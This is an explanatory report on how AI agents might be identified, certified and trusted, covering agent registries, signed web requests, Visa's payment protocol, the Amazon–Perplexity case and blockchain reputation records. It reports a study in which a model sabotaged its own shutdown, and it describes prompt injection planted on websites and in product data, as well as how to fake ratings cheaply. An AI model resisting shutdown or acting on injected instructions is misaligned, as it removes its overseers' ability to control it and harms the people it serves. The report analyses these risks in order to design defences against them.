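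This assumes that AI agents respond to penalties. The paper argues that any system pursuing a goal will change course when a penalty makes one route worse, whether or not the system feels anything. It also cites an online simulation in which language models adjust to changing legal incentives. The simulation is some evidence, but it presents the legal risk to the model directly, and an agent in the middle of a long job may not notice the same risk.

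A penalty also has to reach the right target. The paper illustrates this with twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If both twins care only that one of them succeeds, Anna will willingly take the blame for Betty, and the law has to punish both. Whether the twins should count as one agent or two therefore depends on what they want.

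AI agents are hard to count because they can be copied, split and merged. A copy with all the original's memories seems to have as good a claim to be "the same agent" as the original, but the two can diverge with their next messages. Sub-agents that split a job may share one goal or each pursue their own. When software merges two users' instances, the new instance draws on both histories, while the old ones may keep running. An operator can also replace an agent's model, instructions and memory one at a time, with no obvious point at which the old agent ends. Outsiders have to infer goals from behavior, and two agents can behave alike for different reasons.

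Experimental evidence on whether models care about their copies is limited. The paper cites tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the instructions mentioned shutting down "the machine" rather than "yourself". Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when told that the machine held their only copy. According to the paper, these results suggest that at least some models extend their self-interest to copies, though the results may partly reflect sensitivity to wording.

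One proposal is to create identifiable units instead of trying to discover them among AI systems. An "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, would be a company owned by identified humans and run by AIs. It could hold property and be sued, and a public registry would list its owners and cryptographic keys. An action would count as the company's only if it was signed with a valid key. The AI manager holding the main key could issue tokens that give other AIs limited permissions, such as spending up to $100.

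If the company caused harm, it could lose money that its AIs need for their goals, including money for computing power. The manager would therefore have a reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. Companies whose managers chose badly would run out of money, so the survivors should behave like single agents with coherent goals.

The mechanism is plausible for companies that trade over a long period. It is less reassuring about a company that does serious damage before it fails, especially since Arbel, Goldstein and Salib favor limited liability for the human owners by default. (Lawmakers have begun to consider similar legal entities.)

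### One certified agent and a hundred copies

Suppose a certifier tests a purchasing agent and finds that it overspends on fewer than 1 percent of purchases. If the operator then makes a hundred copies and gives fifty of them a new model, it is unclear which copies the certificate still covers.

Under the 2024 identifier scheme, every copy would get its own instance identifier with a link to the original. The fifty upgraded copies would also get a new system identifier, because they run on a different model. A certificate for the tested system would therefore cover the original and the fifty unchanged copies, as long as their instructions and tools stayed the same. The upgraded copies' identifiers could link to a certified ancestor, but those copies would need their own tests.

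If the certificate showed only that the original's history contained no prompt injection, however, it would soon give a counterparty little information about any of the hundred copies. They all inherit that clean history, but each starts adding to it with its first new message.

*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) defines an agent by its identity, memory and code, and treats the model as a replaceable part. On this view, an upgraded copy can be a legitimate continuation of the original if someone with the authority approves it. That makes sense for unfinished business, since an agent that owes a supplier money should still owe it after an upgrade. But the certifier measured overspending with the old model, and the new one might overspend more, so an upgraded agent can keep its identity without keeping its certificate.

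With thin identity, all 101 agents trace back to the same operator, so a shop can tell who owes it money but not whether the certificate applies.

With thick identity, the number of agents depends on their goals. There may be only one agent, including the upgraded copies, if every copy's goal is just for the operator's purchases to go well, but there are 101 if each copy's goal is to make the purchase itself. Neither count determines what the certificate covers, because two systems can share a goal but differ in how competently they pursue it.

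An A-corp could sign for all 101 agents, and a certificate in its name would be easy to check but misleading about the fifty upgraded ones. A careful manager could give those copies a lower spending limit until someone had tested them.

All of this assumes each copy presents the right credentials. Otsuka and colleagues point out that nobody can enforce an instance's uniqueness without binding it to hardware. Otherwise, an operator could copy the original's credential along with everything else, and an upgraded copy could present it.

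### Pseudonyms, registries and profiles

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a more recent design, which came out of a workshop on August 8 and 9, 2026, with 25 people from universities, AI labs, standards bodies, regulators and industry. They worry that the next attack like the one OpenAI's agents carried out on Hugging Face in July could come from agents that nobody can trace.

An agent would register with a third-party registry, which would link the agent to a principal and give it a pairwise pseudonymous identifier (PPID). The identifier would reveal little on its own, but the registry could connect it to a legal person if necessary. In digital identity systems, "pairwise" usually means that each counterparty sees a different identifier, so two shops can't use the identifiers to link their records of the same customer.

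The agent would also register a profile stating its principal, what it is allowed to do, who authorized that, and possibly its goals. An "agent bill of materials" would list the agent's provider, its underlying models, and the evaluations of the models or the agent.

Suppose a furniture maker's agent asks a payment company to send $40,000 to a timber supplier. The payment company has three options.

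It can ignore the agent's identity and check only that the account holds enough money. This would be reasonable for a $12 payment, because a longer check might cost more than the occasional loss.

The company can ask the registry to confirm that the agent has a PPID. The company then knows that some legal person stands behind the agent and that it can try to trace that person if the payment turns out to be fraudulent. It still doesn't know who the person is or whether the agent is authorized to spend $40,000.

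Or the company can ask to see parts of the profile. The authorization might show that the agent may pay suppliers up to $25,000, in which case the company should stop the transfer and contact the furniture maker. If the limit is $50,000, the company might also look at the evaluations and find that the agent passed a test of resistance to prompt injection. That result is useful, but this particular agent could still be acting on a forged invoice.

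The agent's side may refuse to share its profile, and the payment company may then refuse the transfer. Hadfield and colleagues expect riskier transactions to involve more checks. They believe the scheme could start without new laws or a new government body, if companies adopt standards that mostly exist already.

An accurate profile of the fifty upgraded purchasing agents would list the new model beside an evaluation of the old one, and an attentive counterparty could spot the mismatch. Hadfield and colleagues want identifiers to track an agent's ancestry when someone forks, clones or merges it, but they don't specify when an evaluation no longer applies.

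Pairwise identifiers also make a track record harder to build. If an agent cheats one payment company, the next company sees a different identifier and can't recognize it. The identifiers in the 2024 scheme were meant to do the opposite, by letting services report the same malfunctioning agent to its deployer. A registry could connect the reports without revealing the principal, but it would have to collect complaints, which the workshop's design doesn't include.

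### Objections and replies

**Surveillance.** An agent that shops, books medical appointments and answers messages leaves a detailed record of its user's life. Chan and colleagues warn in their paper on visibility that governments or AI companies could abuse such records. These records are easier to collect than records of what people do themselves, because so much agent activity passes through the companies that run the agents. Removing names may not keep users anonymous, since the times and details in an incident report can help identify them.

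Researchers have proposed collecting less data about low-risk activities and releasing statistics instead of individual records where possible. An outside adjudicator could also approve requests for data about particular users. Hadfield and colleagues would store sensitive data with a neutral third party, which would release it only through due process after an agent caused harm. *How to Count AIs* compares its registry to a credit card system, in which a shop learns that a card is valid but normally only the bank knows whose it is.

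These replies work well against nosy shops but less well against a government whose courts approve whatever it asks for, because a registry gives that government a convenient place to request information. Legislators could require registration only for agents that companies and public bodies operate, and exempt personal agents. Scammers could then describe their agents as personal to avoid registering them.

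Attackers could use identifiers to choose victims. Chan and colleagues explain that if activity logs leaked, an attacker could look for valuable agents, see which websites they visit, and plant prompt injections there. Advertisers and political campaigns could try to influence people's assistants in similar ways. Pairwise identifiers would limit the damage from a leak at one site, but the registry would remain an attractive target.

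Someone could also steal an identifier and commit crimes with it. The 2024 paper on identifiers therefore advises investigators not to treat an identifier as conclusive evidence, because an innocent user may lack the expertise to show that the system failed.

Agent identifiers could burden people acting for themselves. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib reply that their scheme adds no identification duties for them. Formally, it doesn't, but websites may end up testing everyone because an agent that doesn't declare itself may look like a person. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge that people could face extra friction when proving they aren't agents.

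Chan and colleagues propose limiting how fast anyone without an identifier can use a service. The limit would slow down an undeclared agent trying to buy 500 concert tickets but would hardly affect a person buying one. They also want services to remain open to agents without identifiers. People who run their own agents would need an easy way to get identifiers, modeled on Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that automatically issues the certificates websites use for secure connections.

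Bad actors may never register their agents. A reader of AI Frontiers, which published the workshop's proposal, objected that the proposal relies on agents to present their credentials voluntarily. Bad actors can also borrow someone else's identifier or register through a shell company, as MiniMax did to get access to Claude.

Once most honest agents have identifiers, a missing one can be a warning sign. Web browsers now warn people about sites without secure connections, and a bank could be similarly cautious with agents that lack identifiers. But this protects only people who can choose whom they deal with, and *How to Count AIs* gives the example of a pedestrian hit by an AI-operated vehicle, who has no such choice. It adds that some counterparties, such as money launderers, prefer not to know an agent's identity, and that others will skip checks to save money. It concludes that the law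 should eventually require agents to register and businesses to verify them, perhaps starting with finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure.

Voluntary identification schemes seem less useful against fraud and accidents, where the victim often has no chance to ask for credentials. They could still be worthwhile for ordinary trade, because an honest business, such as a furniture maker, wants its payments to go through. Existing law can also identify someone to hold responsible in some cases. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a company that puts its name on a high-risk AI system or substantially modifies it takes on the provider's duties.

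### Where evidence of behavior would come from

All these proposals leave some room for evidence of how an agent behaves, but they give certifiers little guidance on producing it:

| Proposal | Where the evidence would go | How someone would produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, on identifiers (2024) | Incident history, test results, certificates | An auditor reads the agent's history or tests it while it runs |
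| Chan and colleagues, on visibility (2024) | Agent card | Evaluations before use, monitoring and logs during use |
| Chan and colleagues, on infrastructure (2025) | Certificates | Left as a research question |
| *How to Count AIs* (2026) | The A-corp's reputation | Counterparties learn from dealing with it |
| Hadfield and colleagues (2026) | List of evaluations in the profile | Not specified |

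None of them sets a passing score or specifies how many tests an agent would need. Incident histories are also hard to interpret without a count of tasks. Three bad purchases would be an excellent record for an agent that had made a million purchases, but a poor one for an agent that had made a hundred. The 2024 paper's suggested attributes for identifiers include incidents but not usage. The companies that run agents could supply both figures from their logs. Hadfield and colleagues separately propose that AI companies regularly publish data on how their models behave in use.

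*Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) provides a benchmark for a narrower property, whether an agent acts according to its declared identity, which includes its mission, its values and which value takes priority in a conflict. The benchmark keeps the agent's code fixed, starts each run with fresh private data, and changes only the model. A certifier could use the same setup to compare the fifty upgraded purchasing agents with the fifty others. The certifier would also have to measure overspending, because an agent can follow its declared mission and still pay too much.

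## Signed requests: how websites and payment networks recognize agents

Websites have to decide which agents to let in before researchers agree on what an agent's identifier should refer to. According to Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, bot traffic on the internet passed human traffic for the first time in June 2026. The Decoder's *Cloudflare replaces its blanket AI bot block with granular controls* reports that Prince had not expected this until late 2027.

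Sites have usually recognized a bot by its user-agent string or its internet address. But anyone can copy the string, and a cloud company's address reveals little about which customer is renting it. Web Bot Auth instead identifies a bot by a cryptographic signature added to each request. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current version.

### How a site checks a signature

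Suppose a company's shopping agent wants to open a shop's page of kettles.

1. The company creates two matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address it controls.
2. The agent signs its request with the private key. The request also carries the company's address and an expiry time for the signature, ideally no more than 24 hours away.
3. The shop fetches the public key from that address and checks the signature against it. It can keep a copy of the key for later requests.
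4. The shop applies its own policy. It might let the agent in, limit how many pages it can open, or block it.

The shop and the company don't need to have dealt with each other before. A valid signature proves that someone who holds a key published at that address signed certain parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone authorized the request. Browserbase, which runs web browsers for AI agents, says that signing will let it assert "the good intentions" of its customers' agents, but the signature is no evidence of those intentions.

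An agent may sign little more of a request than the shop's domain name. Anyone who sees the request can then attach the same signature to a different request to that shop until the signature expires. Agents can prevent this by also signing the page's address and a fingerprint of the request's contents, but the draft doesn't require either.

The draft also has no way to revoke a key. If someone steals one, the company can only remove it from the published list, and each site keeps accepting it until the site next refreshes its copy of the list. In Meunier and Major's example, a site may keep its copy for a day. That delay is tolerable, but it only starts when the company notices the theft.

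An operator can also abandon its web address and start again at another. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the protocol for honest operators who want sites to recognize them. A good history gives an operator reason to keep its address. But because an operator can easily replace an address that has a bad history, a site has reason to be cautious with any address it hasn't seen before.

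The address identifies an operator's service rather than an individual agent. A hundred copies of a purchasing agent could all sign with the same key, even if fifty of them ran a new model. A shop would need something like Chan and colleagues' instance identifiers to tell the copies apart.

Most web requests carry no signature, so a site can't tell from a missing one whether the sender is a person, a bot or someone trying to hide. Meunier and Major therefore reject, for now, the idea that a missing identifier is a warning sign, though some researchers hope it will eventually become one.

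### A draft standard already in use

Web Bot Auth is still a draft. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published its first version in September 2026. That version replaced an individual draft that Meunier, of Cloudflare, and Major, of Google, had last revised in August. The new draft expires on March 5, 2027, unless the group updates or replaces it.

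Companies adopted the method without waiting for the IETF. *Verify an AI Agent*, a practitioner's guide last reviewed in August 2026, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Cloudflare use it in production. PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication* adds Vercel, Shopify and Visa. In October 2025, Cloudflare and Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, announced a format they had worked on together for lists that help sites find operators' keys. A few days later, Amazon sued Perplexity for sending an agent that didn't identify itself.

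### Cloudflare's program for signed agents

Cloudflare built one of the first trust tiers on top of these signatures. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* defined a "signed agent" as one that is directed by end users, runs on a platform that signs its requests, and complies with Cloudflare's policy. On July 1, 2026, Cloudflare merged signed agents into its older list of Verified bots, which also includes search engine crawlers.

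Cloudflare's *Verified bots* requires an agent to identify itself honestly, by a Web Bot Auth signature or one of two older methods based on internet addresses. The agent must also follow the instructions for bots in a site's robots.txt file, keep its request rate reasonable, and have no record of attacking sites or evading their owners' preferences.

An operator applies through a form that asks what the bot does, how it uses what it reads, and who runs it. Cloudflare's staff used to review every application by hand, but the number of applications per year has grown about sevenfold since 2023. According to Laxman's *BotBase for Operators*, software now does most of the reviewing. It looks for duplicates, checks that the bot's user-agent pattern is distinctive, and tests whether the claimed method of identification works. If the application passes, the bot can enter Cloudflare's directory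 right away.

None of the checks Laxman describes tests how the agent behaves. Cloudflare can still act on what it sees later, and it sees a lot because the traffic passes through its network. An operator can lose Verified status if its traffic doesn't match the purpose it disclosed, if its AI crawler ignores a site's limit on how often it may return, or if its security is poor, such as when it leaves known vulnerabilities unpatched. After repeated violations, Cloudflare may remove every bot the organization owns.

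This makes conduct count for more than it does in Anthropic's or OpenAI's programs, where a clean record earns nothing extra. But the requirements cover only how an agent treats websites, so an agent that politely opens ten pages and then pays $39 for a $25 kettle still meets all of them.

Cloudflare also tells sites whether a single operator controls an agent or many end users can direct it. It calls the second kind an "intermediary" and warns that a site may trust the operator without trusting everyone who uses the service. OpenAI deals with a similar problem in Daybreak by banning resale. Cloudflare can't do that because shopping assistants are meant to serve the public, so it is experimenting with passing on information about the end user.

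### What Visa adds

A shop that takes an order from an agent also needs to know that the payment is good. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, developed with Cloudflare and announced in October 2025, uses the same kind of signature but is open only to agents that Visa has approved (Visa, 2025).

According to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, the agent sends the shop a signed message stating that it intends to look up a product or buy one. The agent adds data showing whether the shopper already has an account with the shop, and it can include payment details. The shop, or a company such as Cloudflare acting for it, checks the signature against Visa's registry of approved agents.

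Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* tells merchants that a valid signature ensures the request comes from a "trustworthy source". Meunier and Major would conclude much less from a signature, so the additional assurance has to come from Visa's admission process.

To join, an agent provider submits its legal name, website, city, country and contact email. It must also give either a business identification number or details of its relationship with an acquirer, the bank that processes card payments for merchants. It registers its keys, meets Visa's compliance and security requirements, and joins several related Visa programs. It then builds its connection in a test environment, moves to a certification environment, and goes live, with Visa's approval at each stage.

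Certification in this environment means that Visa has used test data to check that the provider's integration meets its requirements. Visa's published steps include no test of how the agent shops, such as whether it stays within budget or ignores instructions hidden in a product description. Rubail Birwadker, Visa's global head of growth, told VentureBeat that approved agents meet the company's "standards for trust and reliability" but didn't detail the criteria. Visa may therefore assess agents' conduct privately, but a shop has no way to know which checks a given agent passed.

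A provider can also join through an "agent enabler", a company that connects many agents to Visa under its own identifier. The enabler has to state in each call which provider it is acting for, so Visa can still tell the providers apart.

Visa checks the shopper more closely than the agent's behavior. Before the first purchase, the shopper adds a card, and Visa gives the agent a token that stands in for the card number. The shopper's bank may ask for further proof, such as a one-time code. The shopper then sets up a passkey, a cryptographic credential tied to their device, and uses it to approve a purchase instruction. The agent can't create such an instruction without a passkey unless Visa has approved an exception.

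If the shopper later says they never asked for a kettle, the approved instruction is good evidence that they did. It helps less when the agent buys a kettle the shopper dislikes. Birwadker gave VentureBeat no details about how Visa would handle disputes over purchases that exceed an agent's authority.

Mastercard also has a scheme, Agent Pay, which FStech's *Visa launches protocol for agentic commerce* describes as using its own digital credentials for agents, and Google has a payment protocol called AP2. Visa says it wants the schemes to be compatible. If they aren't, an agent provider may have to go through a separate admission process for each network.

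### Credentials that state who authorized what

An approved purchase instruction is a narrow example of authenticated delegation, in which an agent carries a credential that shows who authorized it, what it is authorized to do, and when the authorization expires. Web Bot Auth does not cover delegation, so sites that need this information must get it another way.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a general system for identifying agents and the users they act for. It builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google". One signed record identifies the user and another identifies the agent. A delegation record links the two and lists what the agent may do and when its authority ends.

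For instance, a business owner could let an agent read invoices in an accounting service until Friday, but not pay them. The service would check all three records and refuse any payment, as well as any request made after Friday. If the agent caused trouble, the records would show whose agent it was and what the owner had allowed.

An agent's owner is more likely to type "sort out my invoices" than to list precise permissions. South and colleagues suggest translating such requests into explicit access rules that a person can review. These rules can limit which invoices the agent opens, but the agent could still misread them.

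In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. That month its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper on agent identity and authorization. The center asked companies how they should identify agents, delegate authority to them, log their actions and limit the damage from prompt injection. It also asked whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only as long as a task. The proposed use cases were agents that companies run for their own office work, security and software development, which is an easier setting than a shop dealing with a stranger's agent.

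Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority went further in January 2026 with its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The framework recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied to a person or department accountable for it, and preventing anyone from delegating permissions they don't hold. It also recommends testing agents before deployment, including whether they follow policies and use their tools correctly. These tests would provide evidence of behavior, but the organization that deploys the agent runs them, so an outsider would have to take its word for the results.

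### Amazon and Perplexity

All of these schemes assume that an agent wants to be recognized. Amazon's suit against Perplexity shows why it might not.

Before the Comet browser came out, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use Amazon's store. Perplexity launched Comet anyway, without the identifying user-agent string. *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Smith, 2026), the appeals court's opinion, describes this choice as "at the core of the dispute". The parties also disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string after Amazon first blocked Comet's assistant.

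The main question in the appeals court was whether the visit was the shopper's or Perplexity's. The Assistant takes screenshots of the shopper's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the store. Amazon argued that this makes Perplexity responsible, because its servers direct the Assistant. It relied on a 2016 ruling against Power Ventures, a company that kept sending messages through Facebook with users' permission after Facebook had told it to stop.

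Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and card number without anyone thinking that Apple visited the store. Perplexity said that its own computers never contacted Amazon's and that the Assistant has no intentions apart from the user's.

The judges found that no earlier case fit well, but they sided with Perplexity. The anti-hacking law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization, and the Assistant is a tool rather than a person, so the shopper was the one who accessed Amazon. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reports that the panel also thought an injunction "would impair consumer choice". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, praised the ruling as legally and technically correct.

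Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The request failed. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that on September 21 Amazon filed an amended complaint that now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The case is back with the trial court.

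Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, the evening before. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can use people's passwords and payment details without seeing them. A signature couldn't settle that disagreement, but a tester could by examining the software.

Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Its argument for openness is strong. The trial court found that Amazon's staff had spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet, and a signature would make most of that work unnecessary. But Amazon, which sells its own AI shopping tools, wants agents to identify themselves partly so that it can block them, and an agent that expects to be blocked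 has no reason to sign.

If a site blocks every agent, operators have a reason to hide that they are using one. Admitting signed agents that behave well encourages operators to identify themselves instead. Congress has begun to consider the separate question of whether shoppers should have a legal right to send an agent.

### Gatekeepers

The companies that run these checks could end up deciding which agents can use the web. Agent Community, a website about AI agents, raises this objection to Cloudflare's program. It describes Cloudflare's list as centralized and curated, and says that agents need a minimum amount of traffic to be admitted and are removed if they become inactive. It argues that the list, which gives Cloudflare's customers quality control, is gatekeeping for everyone else. A traffic minimum would be especially hard on new agents, which can't build up traffic if sites won't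 admit them.

Visa's position raises similar worries. VentureBeat notes that Visa's approval process could favor large technology companies over startups, and that the company declined to say how many agents it had approved or how long vetting takes.

The usual reply is that open standards leave the choice to each site. Laxman writes that "it is ultimately up to the individual site owner" to decide what traffic to allow. The design of Web Bot Auth supports this, since any operator can publish a key without asking permission and any site can check it without Cloudflare's help. Anyone can also publish a list of operators they consider reliable, so a site could choose among several lists or keep its own.

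This reply is more convincing about the signature than about the lists built on it. A large retailer like Amazon can write its own policy, but a small shop will probably accept whatever its provider recommends. Laxman acknowledges that Verified status "increasingly determines" how easily sites on Cloudflare's network can allow a bot. Default settings matter even more. Cloudflare used to let Verified bots through automatically, but now access depends on the bot's category. Since September 15, Cloudflare's defaults for new domains have blocked user-directed agents on pages that show ads, while still admitting search crawlers. Unless the site owner changes that setting, even an agent with a clean record is blocked there.

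Payment networks leave shops less choice. A shop can accept an agent that Visa hasn't approved, but the agent can't get Visa's tokens or use its purchase instructions, so it would have to pay some other way. Publishing the admission criteria and explaining refusals would make the networks' power over agents easier to check. In August, Cloudflare began telling rejected operators what to fix. Neither Cloudflare's directory nor Web Bot Auth gives sites a way to share their experience of an agent with each other, which public reputation records are meant to provide.

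## ERC-8004: a public agent registry with reputation and validation records

ERC-8004 is a draft standard for publishing records about AI agents, including customer ratings, on Ethereum and similar blockchains. These are public ledgers that many computers maintain, so anyone can read the records and no single company can quietly edit or delete them. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed the standard in *ERC-8004* so that agents from different organizations could deal with each other without prior trust. They wanted security to increase with the stakes of the task, which could range from ordering a pizza to making a medical diagnosis.

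Anyone can register an agent under ERC-8004 by paying a transaction fee, without the approval that Visa and Cloudflare require. Each counterparty reads the records and judges the agent for itself.

### The three registries

The Identity Registry gives each agent a numbered token, a unique digital item that its owner can sell. The token points to a file listing the agent's name, description, web addresses and the kinds of evidence it offers. The token belongs to a blockchain wallet, which anyone can create without giving a name. An earlier text of the standard, Ethereum Improvement Proposals' *ERC-8004*, says that cryptography can link the file to the agent but can't guarantee that the capabilities the file advertises work or are harmless.

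The Reputation Registry holds ratings of agents. Anyone can submit a rating from any wallet except those of the agent's owner and operators. A rating is a number with up to two tags, such as "uptime", and it can link to a longer review with a payment receipt. A reviewer can revoke a rating, which marks it as revoked but does not erase it, and anyone can attach a reply.

Earlier drafts let customers rate an agent only if the agent had authorized them, but the current contracts dropped that rule. Some participants in the *ERC-8004* forum thread had argued that it discouraged feedback without stopping fake reviews. The registry publishes no official score. Software can request an average rating, but it must specify which reviewers to include.

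The Validation Registry is for checks on particular pieces of work. The agent's owner or operator asks a named validator to check a job, and the validator posts a result from 0 to 100. Singh (2026), in *What is ERC-8004?*, a guide from the blockchain company Alchemy, describes three methods:

- The validator runs the job again and compares the results. It puts down a deposit, called a stake, which it loses if it reports dishonestly.
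- The agent runs on special hardware that can prove which code it executed, a form of remote attestation.
- The agent supplies a cryptographic proof that a specific model produced the output. This gives the most assurance and currently costs the most.

Rerunning a job works best when the job has a definite answer. Agents' outputs vary from run to run, as a critic in the forum thread objected, so a validator may have to judge whether two honest answers are close enough. The other two methods avoid that problem, but they show only which software ran, and that software may still give a bad answer.

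### One job, from search to review

Suppose a research group's agent wants to pay $20 to have 2,000 photographs labeled.

1. It searches the Identity Registry for agents that offer image labeling and opens one candidate's file.
2. It looks up the candidate in the Reputation Registry and reads the ratings from reviewers it has reason to believe.
3. The two agents agree on the job. The buyer pays through x402, a protocol for making payments over the web, and the seller returns the labels.
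4. The seller asks a validator to check the work. The validator labels a sample of the photographs again and posts a result of 96.
5. The buyer posts a rating of 90 and links it to the payment receipt, so the seller's next customer can see both.

The buyer pays before it knows whether the labels are any good. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes holding the payment in escrow until an evaluator approves the work. If the job expires first, the buyer gets a refund.

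The official registries don't yet support step 4. According to Singh, the standard's developers withdrew the Validation Registry to rework it with trusted-hardware specialists, and teams that need validation currently use outside providers. For now, ERC-8004 mostly offers identities and ratings.

### What the registries contain

The first two registries went live on Ethereum on January 29, 2026, and have since spread to more than twenty networks. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every record from the three busiest networks up to May 13:

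| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings with no declared payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

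Only about 12,000 of the 173,473 registered agents had a valid file that listed a service. Many of the rest were placeholders. Some bulk registration is innocent, since platforms register agents for their users. For example, one account linked to the platform Nookplot transferred 6,909 of its 6,975 tokens to separate addresses.

Registrations have kept growing. In October, a live counter on the analytics site ASPERN showed 941,317 registrations, of which 22 percent had a readable description file.

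Even genuine ratings are often uninformative. In Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026), a reviewer gives an agent a score of 81 and praises its "maturity and long-term vision" without mentioning a task. In another record displayed by Quicknode (2026), a reviewer gives 82 for "accuracy" to an agent that translates blockchain programs back into readable code. The reviewer checked the agent's listing and confirmed that it responded, but doesn't mention testing its translations.

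The numbers don't share a scale either. Xiong and colleagues found that some people rated agents out of 5 and others out of 100 under the same tag, "review". On Base, more than 700 entries recorded revenue, with values up to 4,971. Averaging these entries with ordinary ratings would be meaningless.

To find coordinated reviewers, the researchers traced where each reviewer's wallet got its first funds and grouped wallets with the same source. A shared source suggests coordination but doesn't prove it, because a company might fund wallets for many genuine users. But the largest groups also moved from agent to agent, reusing the same scores and tags, which looks more like the work of software than of independent customers.

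These groups sometimes lowered scores. Among agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ones raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

### The price of praising your own agent

Suppose the labeling agent has 40 honest ratings that average 60, and buyers want at least 90. The owner can't rate the agent from the wallet that owns it, so they create new wallets and pose as satisfied clients. This is a Sybil attack, in which one party pretends to be many. If the fake clients submit $k$ ratings of 100, the average reaches 90 when

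$$\frac{40 \times 60 + 100k}{40 + k} = 90, \qquad k = 120.$$

The median fee for a rating was $0.0027 on Base and $0.055 on Ethereum, so 120 fake ratings would cost about $0.32 on Base or $6.60 on Ethereum, plus a little to fund the wallets. Because the registry enforces no scale, the owner could also raise the average to 90 with a single rating of 1,290.

Buyers could ignore ratings above 100. Xiong and colleagues also recommend using a median or a trimmed mean, so that one extreme value can't dominate. But a median doesn't help once fake ratings outnumber honest ones. In this example, 41 fake ratings of 100 would raise the median to 100, so the owner would need fewer fakes than before.

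Payment receipts, which Singh recommends, seem like a better filter and would screen out nearly all the existing ratings. However, an owner who pays their own agent $20 through a fake client gets the $20 back and loses only the transaction fees.

Faking ratings becomes expensive when the owner has to give up money they can't recover. If a marketplace took a 5 percent commission on each $20 job, 120 fake jobs would cost the owner $120. Reviewers could also put down a deposit that they lose if someone successfully disputes their rating, but somebody would have to judge the disputes.

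Another option is to count all clients controlled by the same owner as one reviewer. With the 120 fake clients counted this way, the average would rise only from 60 to 61. Xiong and colleagues suggest grouping wallets by their source of funds or by a verified identity. An owner can get several sources of funds more easily than several verified identities, but checking identities would give up some of the openness the standard is meant to provide.

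Buyers could instead rely on reviewers they already trust, and on others whom those reviewers trust. *AgentValve* (2026) uses such a network to limit what fake identities can do. Their owner can't gain more total trust from honest agents by creating more of them. This works as long as honest agents are careful about whom they trust.

So far, owners have had little to gain from cheating. Among agents on Base whose payments the researchers could attribute, the median agent had received $0.70. Even so, the registries have collected many dubious ratings, and the incentive to fake ratings will grow if agents start to win valuable work.

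### Can ratings stand in for a certificate?

A buyer can use honest ratings to learn about common, easily noticed failures, such as late delivery or obviously wrong labels. The ratings are much weaker evidence for the kind of claim in a certificate.

An owner with a bad record can abandon it and register a new agent for the price of a transaction. Buyers can respond by treating every new agent as unproven. A proposal in the *ERC-8004* thread would also require a deposit at registration that increases with the value of the jobs an agent can accept, so ten thousand fake agents would need ten thousand deposits. But an owner could still buy an old identity with a good record, because the token is transferable and its ratings go with it. Singh advises checking for changes of ownership before trusting a history. Chan and colleagues' identity binding would go further, since a verified owner's record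 could follow them to their next agent. (Some lawmakers want to put legal registration on a blockchain too.)

Making new identities less attractive also hurts honest newcomers. A good new labeling agent has no ratings, so it can't get the work it needs to earn them. Even an established agent loses its ratings when it moves to another network. The forum proposal would let an established agent endorse a newcomer and lose part of its deposit if the newcomer misbehaves. Escrow seems a simpler remedy for small jobs, because the buyer risks little by trying an unknown agent. A newcomer could also pay for validation of its first few jobs.

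Rare harms are harder to deal with, because a clean record, like a clean test, provides little evidence about them. If the labeling agent leaks a customer's photographs in one job out of 10,000, it has about a 95 percent chance of completing 500 jobs without a leak, so its ratings would probably be spotless. If a leak did happen, the customer might never find out. An outside certifier could do better by trying to provoke a leak, for instance by hiding malicious instructions in a photograph.

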